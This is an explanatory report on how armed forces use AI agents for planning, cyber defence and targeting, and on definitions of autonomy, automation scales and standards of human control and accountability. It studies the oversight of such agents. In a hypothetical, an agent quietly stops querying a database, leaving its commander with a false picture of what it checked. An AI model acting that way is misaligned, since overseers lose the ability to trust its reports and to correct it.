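# Overseeing AI agents, limiting their autonomy and dividing work between humans and machines in armed forces

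## Military AI agents and how armed forces control the use of force

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal in ordinary language, works out steps towards it and carries them out with other software, under limited supervision. Armed forces now use agents for office work, planning, defending computer networks and preparing target options. Most use large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) that companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI built mainly for civilian customers. Militaries have long delegated dangerous decisions to subordinates and held them to limits, but their methods assume that the subordinate is a person. Defence departments are already fielding agents, although it is still unclear how much of this practice applies to software that chooses its own steps.

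### What an AI agent is

Rickli and Knappe (2026) acknowledge in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* that there is no generally agreed definition of agentic AI, though the technical descriptions are similar. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, usually a language model) joined to modules for planning, tool use and memory. The model itself only turns text into more text. Tools are the programs it can call, such as a search engine, a database or a mail server. Memory keeps earlier results available. In the planning loop, the model proposes a step, a tool executes it, and the result returns to the model as new text. The model then proposes the next step, and the loop repeats until it reaches the goal or a limit.

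Engineers call everything around the model "scaffolding", and much of the risk comes from it. The same model may be able to read only one database in one system but have credentials to send orders in another.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose a routine army headquarters job, keeping artillery units in ammunition, as a case study for decision-support software. An agent might do the job roughly as follows. A logistics officer tells it to keep three batteries supplied through Thursday and stay off the northern road. The agent's model breaks this into smaller questions about stocks, expected use, trucks and routes. The agent queries the supply database and gets current figures for two batteries, but the entry for the third is two days old. The officer gave no instruction about stale data, so the agent could use the old figure, estimate a new one or message the battery.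 In this example, it messages the battery, stores the reply in memory and calculates that the third battery will run short on Wednesday. It then calls a routing tool and finds that the only road open to heavy trucks is the northern one. Depending on its configuration, the agent would either hand the problem back to the officer or split the load among lighter trucks taken from a different unit and draft the convoy order. Whether the draft waits in the officer's queue or goes straight to the transport company depends on permissions that somebody set beforehand.

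A chatbot would only explain how to plan a resupply. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* uses a holiday to show how an agent differs from a generative tool. The generative tool suggests when to visit Italy, while the agent books the flights and the hotel. In the resupply example, a decision-support system would follow steps set by its designers to display the coming shortfall and rank the supply routes, then leave the decision to the officer.

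A 2026 policy paper from ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) cites pre-programmed weapons that can engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot: the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the Aegis combat system and the Patriot missile battery. In one sense of a disputed word, these weapons are more autonomous than almost any office agent. But older systems of this kind run on fixed if-then code, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output, whereas an AI agent's steps don't exist until the model generates them.

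Rickli and Knappe treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it when its goal and environment are more complex and when it is more independent and adaptable. They also warn of "agent washing", the rebranding of ordinary chatbots as agents, and cite a 2025 report that found only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents had real ones.

The stale stock figure in the resupply job is a small example of a larger problem. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that the features that make language-model agents attractive to armed forces (initiative, interpretation, goal-directedness and changing memory) also push human judgment aside. It concludes that some, but not all, of these agents are unfit for lethal use. US Army researchers have met the problem while building COA-GPT, a planning testbed ("COA" stands for course of action). The U.S.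 Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* lists communicating intent clearly to machines as a major scientific hurdle. The researchers' partial remedy is to let leaders draw on a shared map as well as type.

### What is in use in late 2026

Armed forces want agents because the agents can now do long jobs. The evaluator METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete on about half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) notes that this length rose from four minutes in 2023 to more than 16 hours by August 2026. Performance is uneven, however. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six tries but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

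The best-documented deployments are American. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, opened in December 2025 for back-office work. It offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Officials quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) said that by September 2026 some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million used it nearly every day. Earlier that year, a senior official said staff had built 100,000 agents on it.

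That last number is hard to interpret. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access to the portal who complained in September that "I can't build agents" there or connect it to an inbox. The count and the complaint could both be true if many of the 100,000 are little more than chatbots with saved instructions. The count is a better measure of enthusiasm for agents than of how much power they have been given.

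Army Cyber Command provides a clearer example of software that acts. Its Task Force Lexington, set up in April 2026, began with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the agents train in an isolated test environment, where people check and retrain them before the command lets them work on the Army's own network. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command and was describing his own programme, said that it treats each agent like a human operator, loosens the limits as the agent improves, and has seen none stray so far.

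Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, is closer to combat. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn findings into options for commanders "within seconds", according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release from the Department of War (a second name the Department of Defense now uses). The release states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The department's AI website describes the project's scope more broadly, as running from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The office in charge, the Chief Digital and AI Office, was renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November but kept the same mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*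 (2026).

### The kill chain and the person's place in it

The kill chain is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Maven Smart System, software that Palantir built for the Pentagon, lets users carry out most of these steps in one interface. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in drone or satellite pictures with a yellow box. A user selects one, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effects through the same interface. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the work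 of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Most of this is decision support. Language models came later, along with Maven Agent Studio, a tool that gives users assistants able to work with their organisation's data and software.

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop proceeds unless a person intervenes. These terms fit agents less well than machines that make one decision at a time. An officer may approve every strike, but only after agents have searched the feeds, discarded most of what they found and ranked the rest with nobody watching. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war with Iran, said in April 2026 that "humans are always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use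 of AI in fight against Iran* reports that he had been more specific a month earlier, assigning people the final decisions on "what to shoot", what not to shoot and when, which come after any searching and ranking by agents.

The speed of the campaign makes the earlier steps matter more. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). That averages about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. We can't tell from this average how long anyone spent on a given target, because many teams work at once and planners prepare many targets before a war begins. Former officials interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought the software had largely done what its makers designed it to do and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

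### Venezuela and Iran: what is documented and what is reported

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in Caracas (IBTimes UK, *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation*). All the evidence that they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who said the military used the model during the raid as well as in the preparations, but Axios could not confirm what the model did. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military accessed Claude through Palantir's software, which Reuters could not immediately verify. Anthropic declines to comment on any specific operation. None of these accounts describes Claude acting as an agent, and they are equally consistent with it summarising intercepts or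 satellite imagery.

The record on Iran is firmer, at least about the Maven platform. Stanley stated under oath in June that Maven had enabled US forces to strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael indirectly confirmed that Maven had used Claude when he told Vincent and other reporters in September that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. The move followed a dispute in which Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". Claude's contribution to particular strikes still rests on reporting. Rickli and Knappe relay accounts that it proposed hundreds of targets in order of priority, with coordinates.

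*Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP story carried by Space War, relies on the same sworn statement. In it, Stanley said that Grok was in use within the Maven programme and, separately, credited Maven with the opening strikes. In mid-February, two weeks before the war, Axios had reported that Claude was the only such model available on the military's classified platforms. The statement therefore places Grok in Maven by June, but it is weak evidence that Grok had any part in the first four days.

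### How armed forces already control delegated force

Commanders cannot make every decision themselves, so armed forces are organised largely to control how decisions are delegated. The chain of command gives every order a named issuer and every unit one superior, so that authority can be traced upwards. Commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state, gives subordinates a goal to work towards when the plan fails or they lose radio contact. Rules of engagement set out when, where and how units may use force. For instance, they may require positive identification of a target, or a senior officer's approval for strikes with high expected civilian harm.

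The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians, to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. Lawyers advise commanders on targets and review new weapons before forces field them. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol but conducts such reviews under its own policy.

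Nichols, a US officer who runs dozens of agents on home computers as a hobby, thinks that the existing system can absorb agents. He would place them under commanders as subordinates, qualify them task by task and give them intent as he would to troops. The main difficulty, he concedes, is that an agent does not become answerable for a position by accepting it, as a person does, so the commander has to own every authority and risk.

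AI agents raise problems beyond accountability. Commander's intent works because officers and sergeants share years of training, so a sergeant told to "keep the batteries supplied" knows which units must not lose their trucks. Rules of engagement use terms such as "hostile intent", which soldiers learn to apply through drill and example. Legal review assumes that the system under review stays fairly stable, yet the Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven within months. It is also unclear how far weapons review applies to software that only makes recommendations. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) argues that each capability of an agent brings a kind of control failure unknown in older military automation, and that current governance frameworks cannot detect or measure these failures. This may understate the value of the older controls, which still determine who may order a strike,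 though they are much weaker over everything an agent does before the order is given.

### Six questions for any framework

1. Which systems does it cover? A rule for autonomous weapons, which in US policy means weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated, will miss an agent that only writes the list of options.

2. What may each system do unasked? Reading a database, drafting an order, sending it and changing a live network are different permissions, and one agent may hold them all.

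3. Who may authorise a system, and who can stop it? A Pentagon security official told Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge. The outlet's summary of that official's view was that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

4. How do people and machines divide the work? A cell of 20 that does the work of 2,000 has fewer people to notice a mistake.

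5. What evidence must a force have before use, and what must it keep collecting during use? *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) examines eight assumptions behind established test methods and how the properties of agents violate them.

6. Who answers for failure? The candidates include the commander who relied on the agent, the official who approved it, the staff member who configured it and the company that supplied the model.

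## What autonomy means and whether it comes in levels

A rule on autonomous weapons covers only what its definitions include, and most discussion of these weapons uses the US Department of Defense's definitions. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by whether the operator or the system selects the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system whose operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system is designed to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find and track possible targets, point them out and choose when to fire, provided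 the operator decides what to hit.

In American usage, a gun that fires by itself is therefore autonomous, not semi-autonomous, even if a sailor is watching and ready to stop it. The definition's wording has barely changed since Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That version used the phrase "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

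NATO's terminology database defines autonomy as a system's ability to function in line with desired goals, within programmed parameters and "without outside intervention", based on acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness". In *Bounded Autonomy*, the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen presents this definition alongside the American one. The database had no entry for autonomous weapons when he consulted it in 2023.

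NATO's definition can apply to any system, armed or not, whereas the American one covers only weapons and depends on a single function. Schraagen takes NATO's phrase "without outside intervention" to exclude systems that an operator can override, which the Pentagon would still call autonomous. That reading may be too strict, since a system can be able to work alone even when an operator can override it. NATO's reference to knowledge and awareness is harder to reconcile with the American definition, which requires neither and which a weapon can meet without any AI.

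### Four test cases

The table applies both definitions to four systems. The NATO column is a literal reading of its text.

| System | Directive 3000.09 | NATO's definition of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Arguable |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Autonomous | Arguable |
| Guided missile with a chosen target | Semi-autonomous if it homes by itself; outside the directive if an operator steers it | Arguable if it homes by itself |
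| Software that fuses sensor data and nominates targets | Outside the directive, unless it is part of a weapon system | Probably autonomous if it runs unprompted |

Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper date from the 1970s and use no AI. Sailors switch the gun on and set limits for features such as an incoming object's speed and angle of approach. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything within those limits, including friendly aircraft. Schraagen points out that calling this autonomy in NATO's sense depends on counting a stored target profile as "acquired knowledge" and a running radar track as "situational awareness".

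Israel's Harpy munition has targeted radars since the early 1990s. A crew launches it into a general area, where it flies a search pattern until it detects a radar that matches its settings, then dives into it. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American defence analysts whom Schraagen discusses, class such munitions as autonomous, unlike guided missiles, because nobody has chosen the particular radar. They argued in 2015 that without this distinction every guided weapon of the past 75 years would count as autonomous. Schraagen finds the distinction superficial because people programmed the Harpy's target settings too.

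His objection overlooks that an operator can check what stands next to a radar only if they know which radar the weapon will hit. They know this when they fire a missile at one radar, but not when they program a munition to hunt for radars. Similarly, under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not.

Guided missiles blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself after launch but still counts as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. For missiles that lock on only after launch, the directive relies on crews following procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a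 tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one or whether the operator's choice of target lapsed when the formation broke up.

The same hardware can also fall into different categories. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act. The directive only partly supports this, because its approval rules treat a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. An order to leave the autonomous mode off would therefore probably not change the category.

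The fourth case matters most for agents. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", unarmed platforms and all cyberspace capabilities, so it does not cover stand-alone targeting software. If a manufacturer builds the same software into a weapon, pointing out possible targets to an operator becomes a semi-autonomous function. NATO's definition nearly reverses the American result. It is doubtful whether the gun meets that definition, but software that keeps its own picture of the battlefield and works towards a goal fits it rather well.

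The directive does not cover most of the agents now in American service. Army Cyber Command's agents work in cyberspace, the office agents on GenAI.mil are not weapons, and the department describes Agent Network as producing options for commanders. Weapons that the directive covers must have controls that trained operators can readily understand and clear ways to switch functions off, and they must undergo realistic testing. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get operator input before continuing. These requirements do not apply to a free-standing agent that nominates targets. The department's AI principles do apply to such an agent, and one of them covers the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but they are far more general.

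The exclusion also depends heavily on the word "potential". Under the directive, software that identifies a *potential* target is cueing, while software that identifies a target for engagement is selecting. Suppose an agent sends an officer 300 names and the officer approves them all in an hour. On paper, the officer selected 300 targets. Whether that is true in substance depends on how much the officer checked them, which the definition does not address.

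The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human operator in the loop, and much of it concerns weapons that by definition can fire without anyone approving the shot. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

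### Scales of automation

The Pentagon's three terms look like rungs on a ladder, though operator-supervised weapons are in fact a subset of autonomous ones. Engineers have tried to build proper ladders since the 1970s. The best known comes from research on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. In the version that later researchers usually quote, they are roughly these:

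1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always reports.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

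Moving from level five to level six takes the human from in the loop to on the loop, so an operator who does nothing at level six permits the action instead of preventing it.

The scale works well for one decision at a time, but the nominating software makes many. It recommends strikes, which puts it at level four. It also discards most of the sensor data without notifying anyone, which puts it at eight or above. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and giving each stage its own level, so that a system has a profile instead of a single number. The close-in gun and the radar hunter are high on all four stages. The guided missile is low on deciding and high on acting. The nominating software is high on gathering and analysis, middling on deciding and at the lowest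 level on acting.

The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers only the last two of these stages, but an agent in a targeting cell does most of its work in the first two.

The newest military scale, in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), returns to a single sequence, with five levels for AI in command. The US National Defense University published the paper, but it gives Annett and Giordano's own views, not official policy. At level one, assistive AI gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. At level two, advisory AI ranks options and so begins to frame the choice before the person has considered it. At level three, the system carries out limited tasks while a person watches and can intervene. At level four, it selects and acts on its own within defined missions, which moves human authority back to design and authorisation. At level five, it adapts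 and directs itself, and nobody oversees it at the moment of action.

Annett and Giordano pair each level with a typical effect on human thinking and a remedy. At level three, for example, people may start to monitor passively, and the remedy is to build in fixed points where someone must review and intervene. Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They present no experiment showing that these effects appear at the levels given in their table, so the model is best read as a set of warnings in a sensible order. The model also has the problem of describing autonomy with a single number. An agent that ranks options is at level two by its output, but it may search for options, discard some and query other systems with the freedom of level three or four.

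### The case against levels

The Pentagon's own advisers had rejected such scales 14 years earlier. After a task force reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy", the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the department abandon the idea.

Its main argument was that a system does several tasks at once, and each can be divided differently between person and computer. A drone may fly itself between waypoints while its sensor operator picks out every vehicle by hand, so it is at two levels at the same time. The division also changes between take-off, the mission itself and landing. The board added that Sheridan had devised his levels as a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, but military planners later misread them as a development plan in which each level was harder and better than the last.

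According to the board, this misreading led programmes to pursue the next level of autonomy, spending money on more capable machine functions and neglecting the interface and the people working with the machines. The resulting designs were brittle, and the services added staff to compensate. Talk of levels also encouraged commanders to fear machines that act without limits, though in the board's view no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

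Instead of levels, the board wanted designers to record whether the person or the computer does each mental task, for every rank from vehicle operator to mission commander and for every phase of a mission. Designers would also have to state the trade-offs, such as when software that plans perfectly for expected conditions may cope badly with surprises. The board used drone patrols to illustrate hidden staffing demands. The services had expected to fly about 20 at a time, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol.

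The engineer David Kaber objects to levels on different grounds. His 2018 framework, as Schraagen describes it, counts a system as autonomous only if it can survive in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. Anything less is automation, and "semi-autonomous" is a misnomer. The close-in gun is not autonomous by this test because it does not set its own goals. Schraagen notes that almost no existing weapon would then count as autonomous, though the "highly automated" ones would be just as lethal. He concludes that current weapons have only bounded autonomy.

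The argument for keeping levels is mostly practical. A commander with 40 systems cannot study a table of task allocations for each one before approving a plan, but a short label fits into an order. Annett and Giordano defend their table as a "practical tool" for seeing where someone needs to intervene. Scales also help researchers. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several levels within one control task, which is hard to do without first defining them.

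The two sides are partly talking about different uses of levels. The board objected to using them to guide the design and purchase of systems, and that objection is convincing. A label in an order serves a narrower purpose, but it has to refer to a specific function. "May draft convoy orders, may not send them" is still short, and a logistics officer learns much more from it than from "level three".

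### Proposals from 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) reopened the question in June by ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due in early September, but no reliable report of a new text had appeared by early December.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for the updated directive to cover software. The directive's definition is based on a function, selecting and engaging targets, but people still read it as being about physical objects such as drones and missiles. In Ukraine, drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A single small attack drone can need three to six people, so both armies depend on software for coordination. The paper argues that once this software assigns targets and decides when to strike,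 it is the weapon system.

CSIS would define an autonomous weapon as "any agent", in a munition or in the software directing one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also says the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is a much broader scope. The definition excludes software that nominates targets, as long as a person approves each strike. The broader statement would cover that software, but it might also cover the agent that keeps artillery batteries supplied with ammunition.

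The paper also shows how loose the existing vocabulary is. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Its example of Russian progress is the V2U, a drone that Just Security describes as reportedly able to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved.

Another problem with a definition built on the word "agent" is that companies use the word differently. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares how leading technology and consulting firms define AI agents across seven features, including memory, planning and the use of a language model. Autonomy is the only feature they all require, and they disagree about what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey seems to count them as rudimentary agents. A buyer who asks for "agentic capabilities" could therefore receive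 either a chatbot or a system with more freedom than anyone intended.

The brief instead classifies systems by their place in an organisation. Its criteria are where a system sits in the workflow, what it may start without approval, whether it works with people or with other agents, who is responsible when it acts, how earlier design decisions shape its output, and which human routines it disrupts. The resupply agent of the previous section, for example, might draft convoy orders and be allowed to message a battery unasked but not to move a truck. It might work for one logistics officer, who answers for the result, and its output might depend on whoever chose its databases. It might also replace a daily telephone call in which a sergeant used to mention problems that no database held, an effect that a scale of autonomy levels would not show.

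These questions help describe a system but do not rank its autonomy, and officials need a ranking to decide how much testing to require. CSIS provides one by recommending rigorous scenario testing for "high-autonomy" agents that touch critical systems and allowing lighter evaluation for "low-autonomy advisory tools", but it does not say where the boundary lies. Software that nominates targets is advisory in form, so it could qualify for lighter evaluation, although CSIS would still have evaluators measure its effect on the quality and speed of decisions.

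Just Security proposes a smaller change. It would keep the Pentagon's categories, specify how tightly bounded a target group must be, and state where to place "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for using agents alongside commanders. Horowitz, who was in charge of the Pentagon's last revision, told NOTUS that the current text was meant to adapt to new technology, which gives this approach some support. Clearer wording could settle the case of the scattered tanks. Agents are harder to classify, because every category in the directive depends on what a weapon does after someone activates it, and an agent that nominates targets has usually finished its work by then.

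## What human control and accountability require

Definitions of autonomy determine which systems a rule covers, but not what people must still do once a system is in use. Governments use three rival phrases for that requirement. Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control" over the use of force, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and recent UN drafts call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A force can satisfy one of these standards and fail another.

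### Three standards

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, credits the campaign group Article 36 with popularising the term "meaningful human control". The group's principle, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), is that people and not "computers and their algorithms" should remain in control of decisions about lethal operations, and so remain morally responsible for them. Supporters preferred "control" to "judgment", which seemed too passive because an officer may judge a situation correctly but be unable to change it. The word "meaningful" rules out cases where an operator presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. The principle also makes humans responsible for each individual attack.

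How much control is enough remains unclear, and several governments consider the phrase too ambiguous for law. A NATO research team tried to make control more concrete by breaking it into six dimensions. A person needs freedom to choose among possible actions, a way to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system's state, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Each is a matter of degree. Boardman and McNeish contrast this with "nominal human control", where someone is present mainly to satisfy a policy and has too little time, knowledge or power to affect the result.

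Under the Pentagon's standard, a commander can exercise the required judgment hours before the shot, such as when deciding to send a radar-hunting munition into a particular area. Control alone does not meet the standard, because a gunner who steers a missile by hand into the wrong house has full control of it but has used very little judgment. The word "appropriate" weakens the standard. The United States has defended it as deliberately flexible, which leaves the department to decide how much judgment its own weapons need.

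The UN phrase comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under a treaty on conventional weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, requires both judgement and control to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning while in use, without human intervention. The American directive has separate rules about time and area, but neither its judgment standard nor "meaningful human control" includes such a list of measures.

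The disputed part is "context-appropriate". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair asked delegates whether people may sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Turkey's position implies that they may. On the group's last day in September 2026, its delegate said that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. Read that way, the UN phrase is close to the American one.

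At the same meeting, the chair stated for the record that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, much as in the American directive. The group adopted its report by consensus that night, as a later United Nations (2026) transcript confirms. But a conference in November did not settle whether any future measures will bind states, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

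Both official standards apply to weapons. An agent that only proposes targets falls outside the American directive and also outside the UN draft, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. "Meaningful human control" concerns the use of force rather than a class of device, so it is the easiest of the three to apply to agents, provided it can be clearly defined.

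### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, start from the debate about free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which a person acts, and turn the two conditions into requirements for the whole arrangement of people and machines.

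They call the first condition tracking. A decision-making system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the effects. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P stand for "children are present at the target". A system tracks P if two statements hold:

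- If P were true, the system would report P.
- If P were false, the system would not report P.

Human control requires a system to respond correctly when the facts change, so being right in current conditions is not enough. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A probabilistic system can meet the requirement if it responds reliably enough for its purpose. The system must also respond to changes in people's reasons, so that it does not carry out an attack when the commander no longer has grounds for one.

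The theory doesn't specify whose reasons count, which could be the commander's, the designer's or the legislature's. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a system tracks those reasons because they disagree about what it should respond to. Tracking also doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, and is guilty because of that control.

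The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them accountable for those effects. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash despite being incapable at the time, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check before the flight that it will let him do his duty, and its designers must make this check possible.

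Commanders may find it hard to decide whether to use an autonomous weapon. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider first, including how accurate the weapon is compared with crewed weapons, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether conditions call for closer supervision, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. The military lawyer Mark Roorda had argued that following NATO's existing targeting procedures keeps such weapons under sufficient control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that nobody needs to be present at the moment of attack, but they doubt that a procedure gives commanders the understanding it assumes they have.

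### A target list that changes overnight

Suppose a brigade commander approves 40 targets at ten in the evening and tells an agent to keep the list current until morning. She gives priority to air-defence command posts and rules out anything near a registered civilian shelter. During the night the agent reads new drone imagery and radio intercepts, removes nine entries, adds twelve and reorders the rest. At half past six an officer receives 43 targets and, under the commander's schedule, has 20 minutes to approve them.

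To test for tracking, someone has to ask how the target list would have changed if the night had gone differently. If the commander wants a bridge destroyed only to delay a reserve battalion, for example, the agent should take the bridge off the list if the battalion turns back. The agent may also identify command posts by the density of their radio traffic. All twelve of its additions could be correct even though it relies on a signal that doesn't distinguish a command post from an ambulance dispatch centre. Reading the list would not show how the agent chose its targets. The force would have to replay the night many times with altered facts, and because the agent's memory changes as it works, the results may not hold the next day.

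Tracing can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose an engineer at the company that built the agent knows that it stops querying a database after repeated time-outs, but assumes that army staff check every addition to the list. The commander accepts responsibility for the list, but believes the agent consults every database every time. Neither of them both understands the system and accepts responsibility, as the condition requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of gap between programmers and commanders. It is easier to repair than a failure of tracking because a good briefing might be enough, but the briefing would go out of date if the agent started avoiding another database overnight.

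Under the American standard, the officer's 20 minutes may well count as human judgment. The UN measure against systems that change their own mission parameters does not cover this agent, though the agent seems to fit that description, because the measure applies only to weapons that can attack without an operator and this agent needs the officer's approval. The officer does badly on NATO's six dimensions. He is free to delete entries, but he has about 28 seconds for each and little idea why the agent added them.

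### The Oslo argument

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, doubts that human approval of this kind can have much substance. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* is about language-model agents that do data fusion, which means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. Older fusion software needs its goals set in advance. It can raise an alarm when something crosses a perimeter, for example, but only if somebody has programmed the perimeter. A commander could tell an agent during an operation that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks, and the agent could search every camera feed for the colour of the hostage's clothes.

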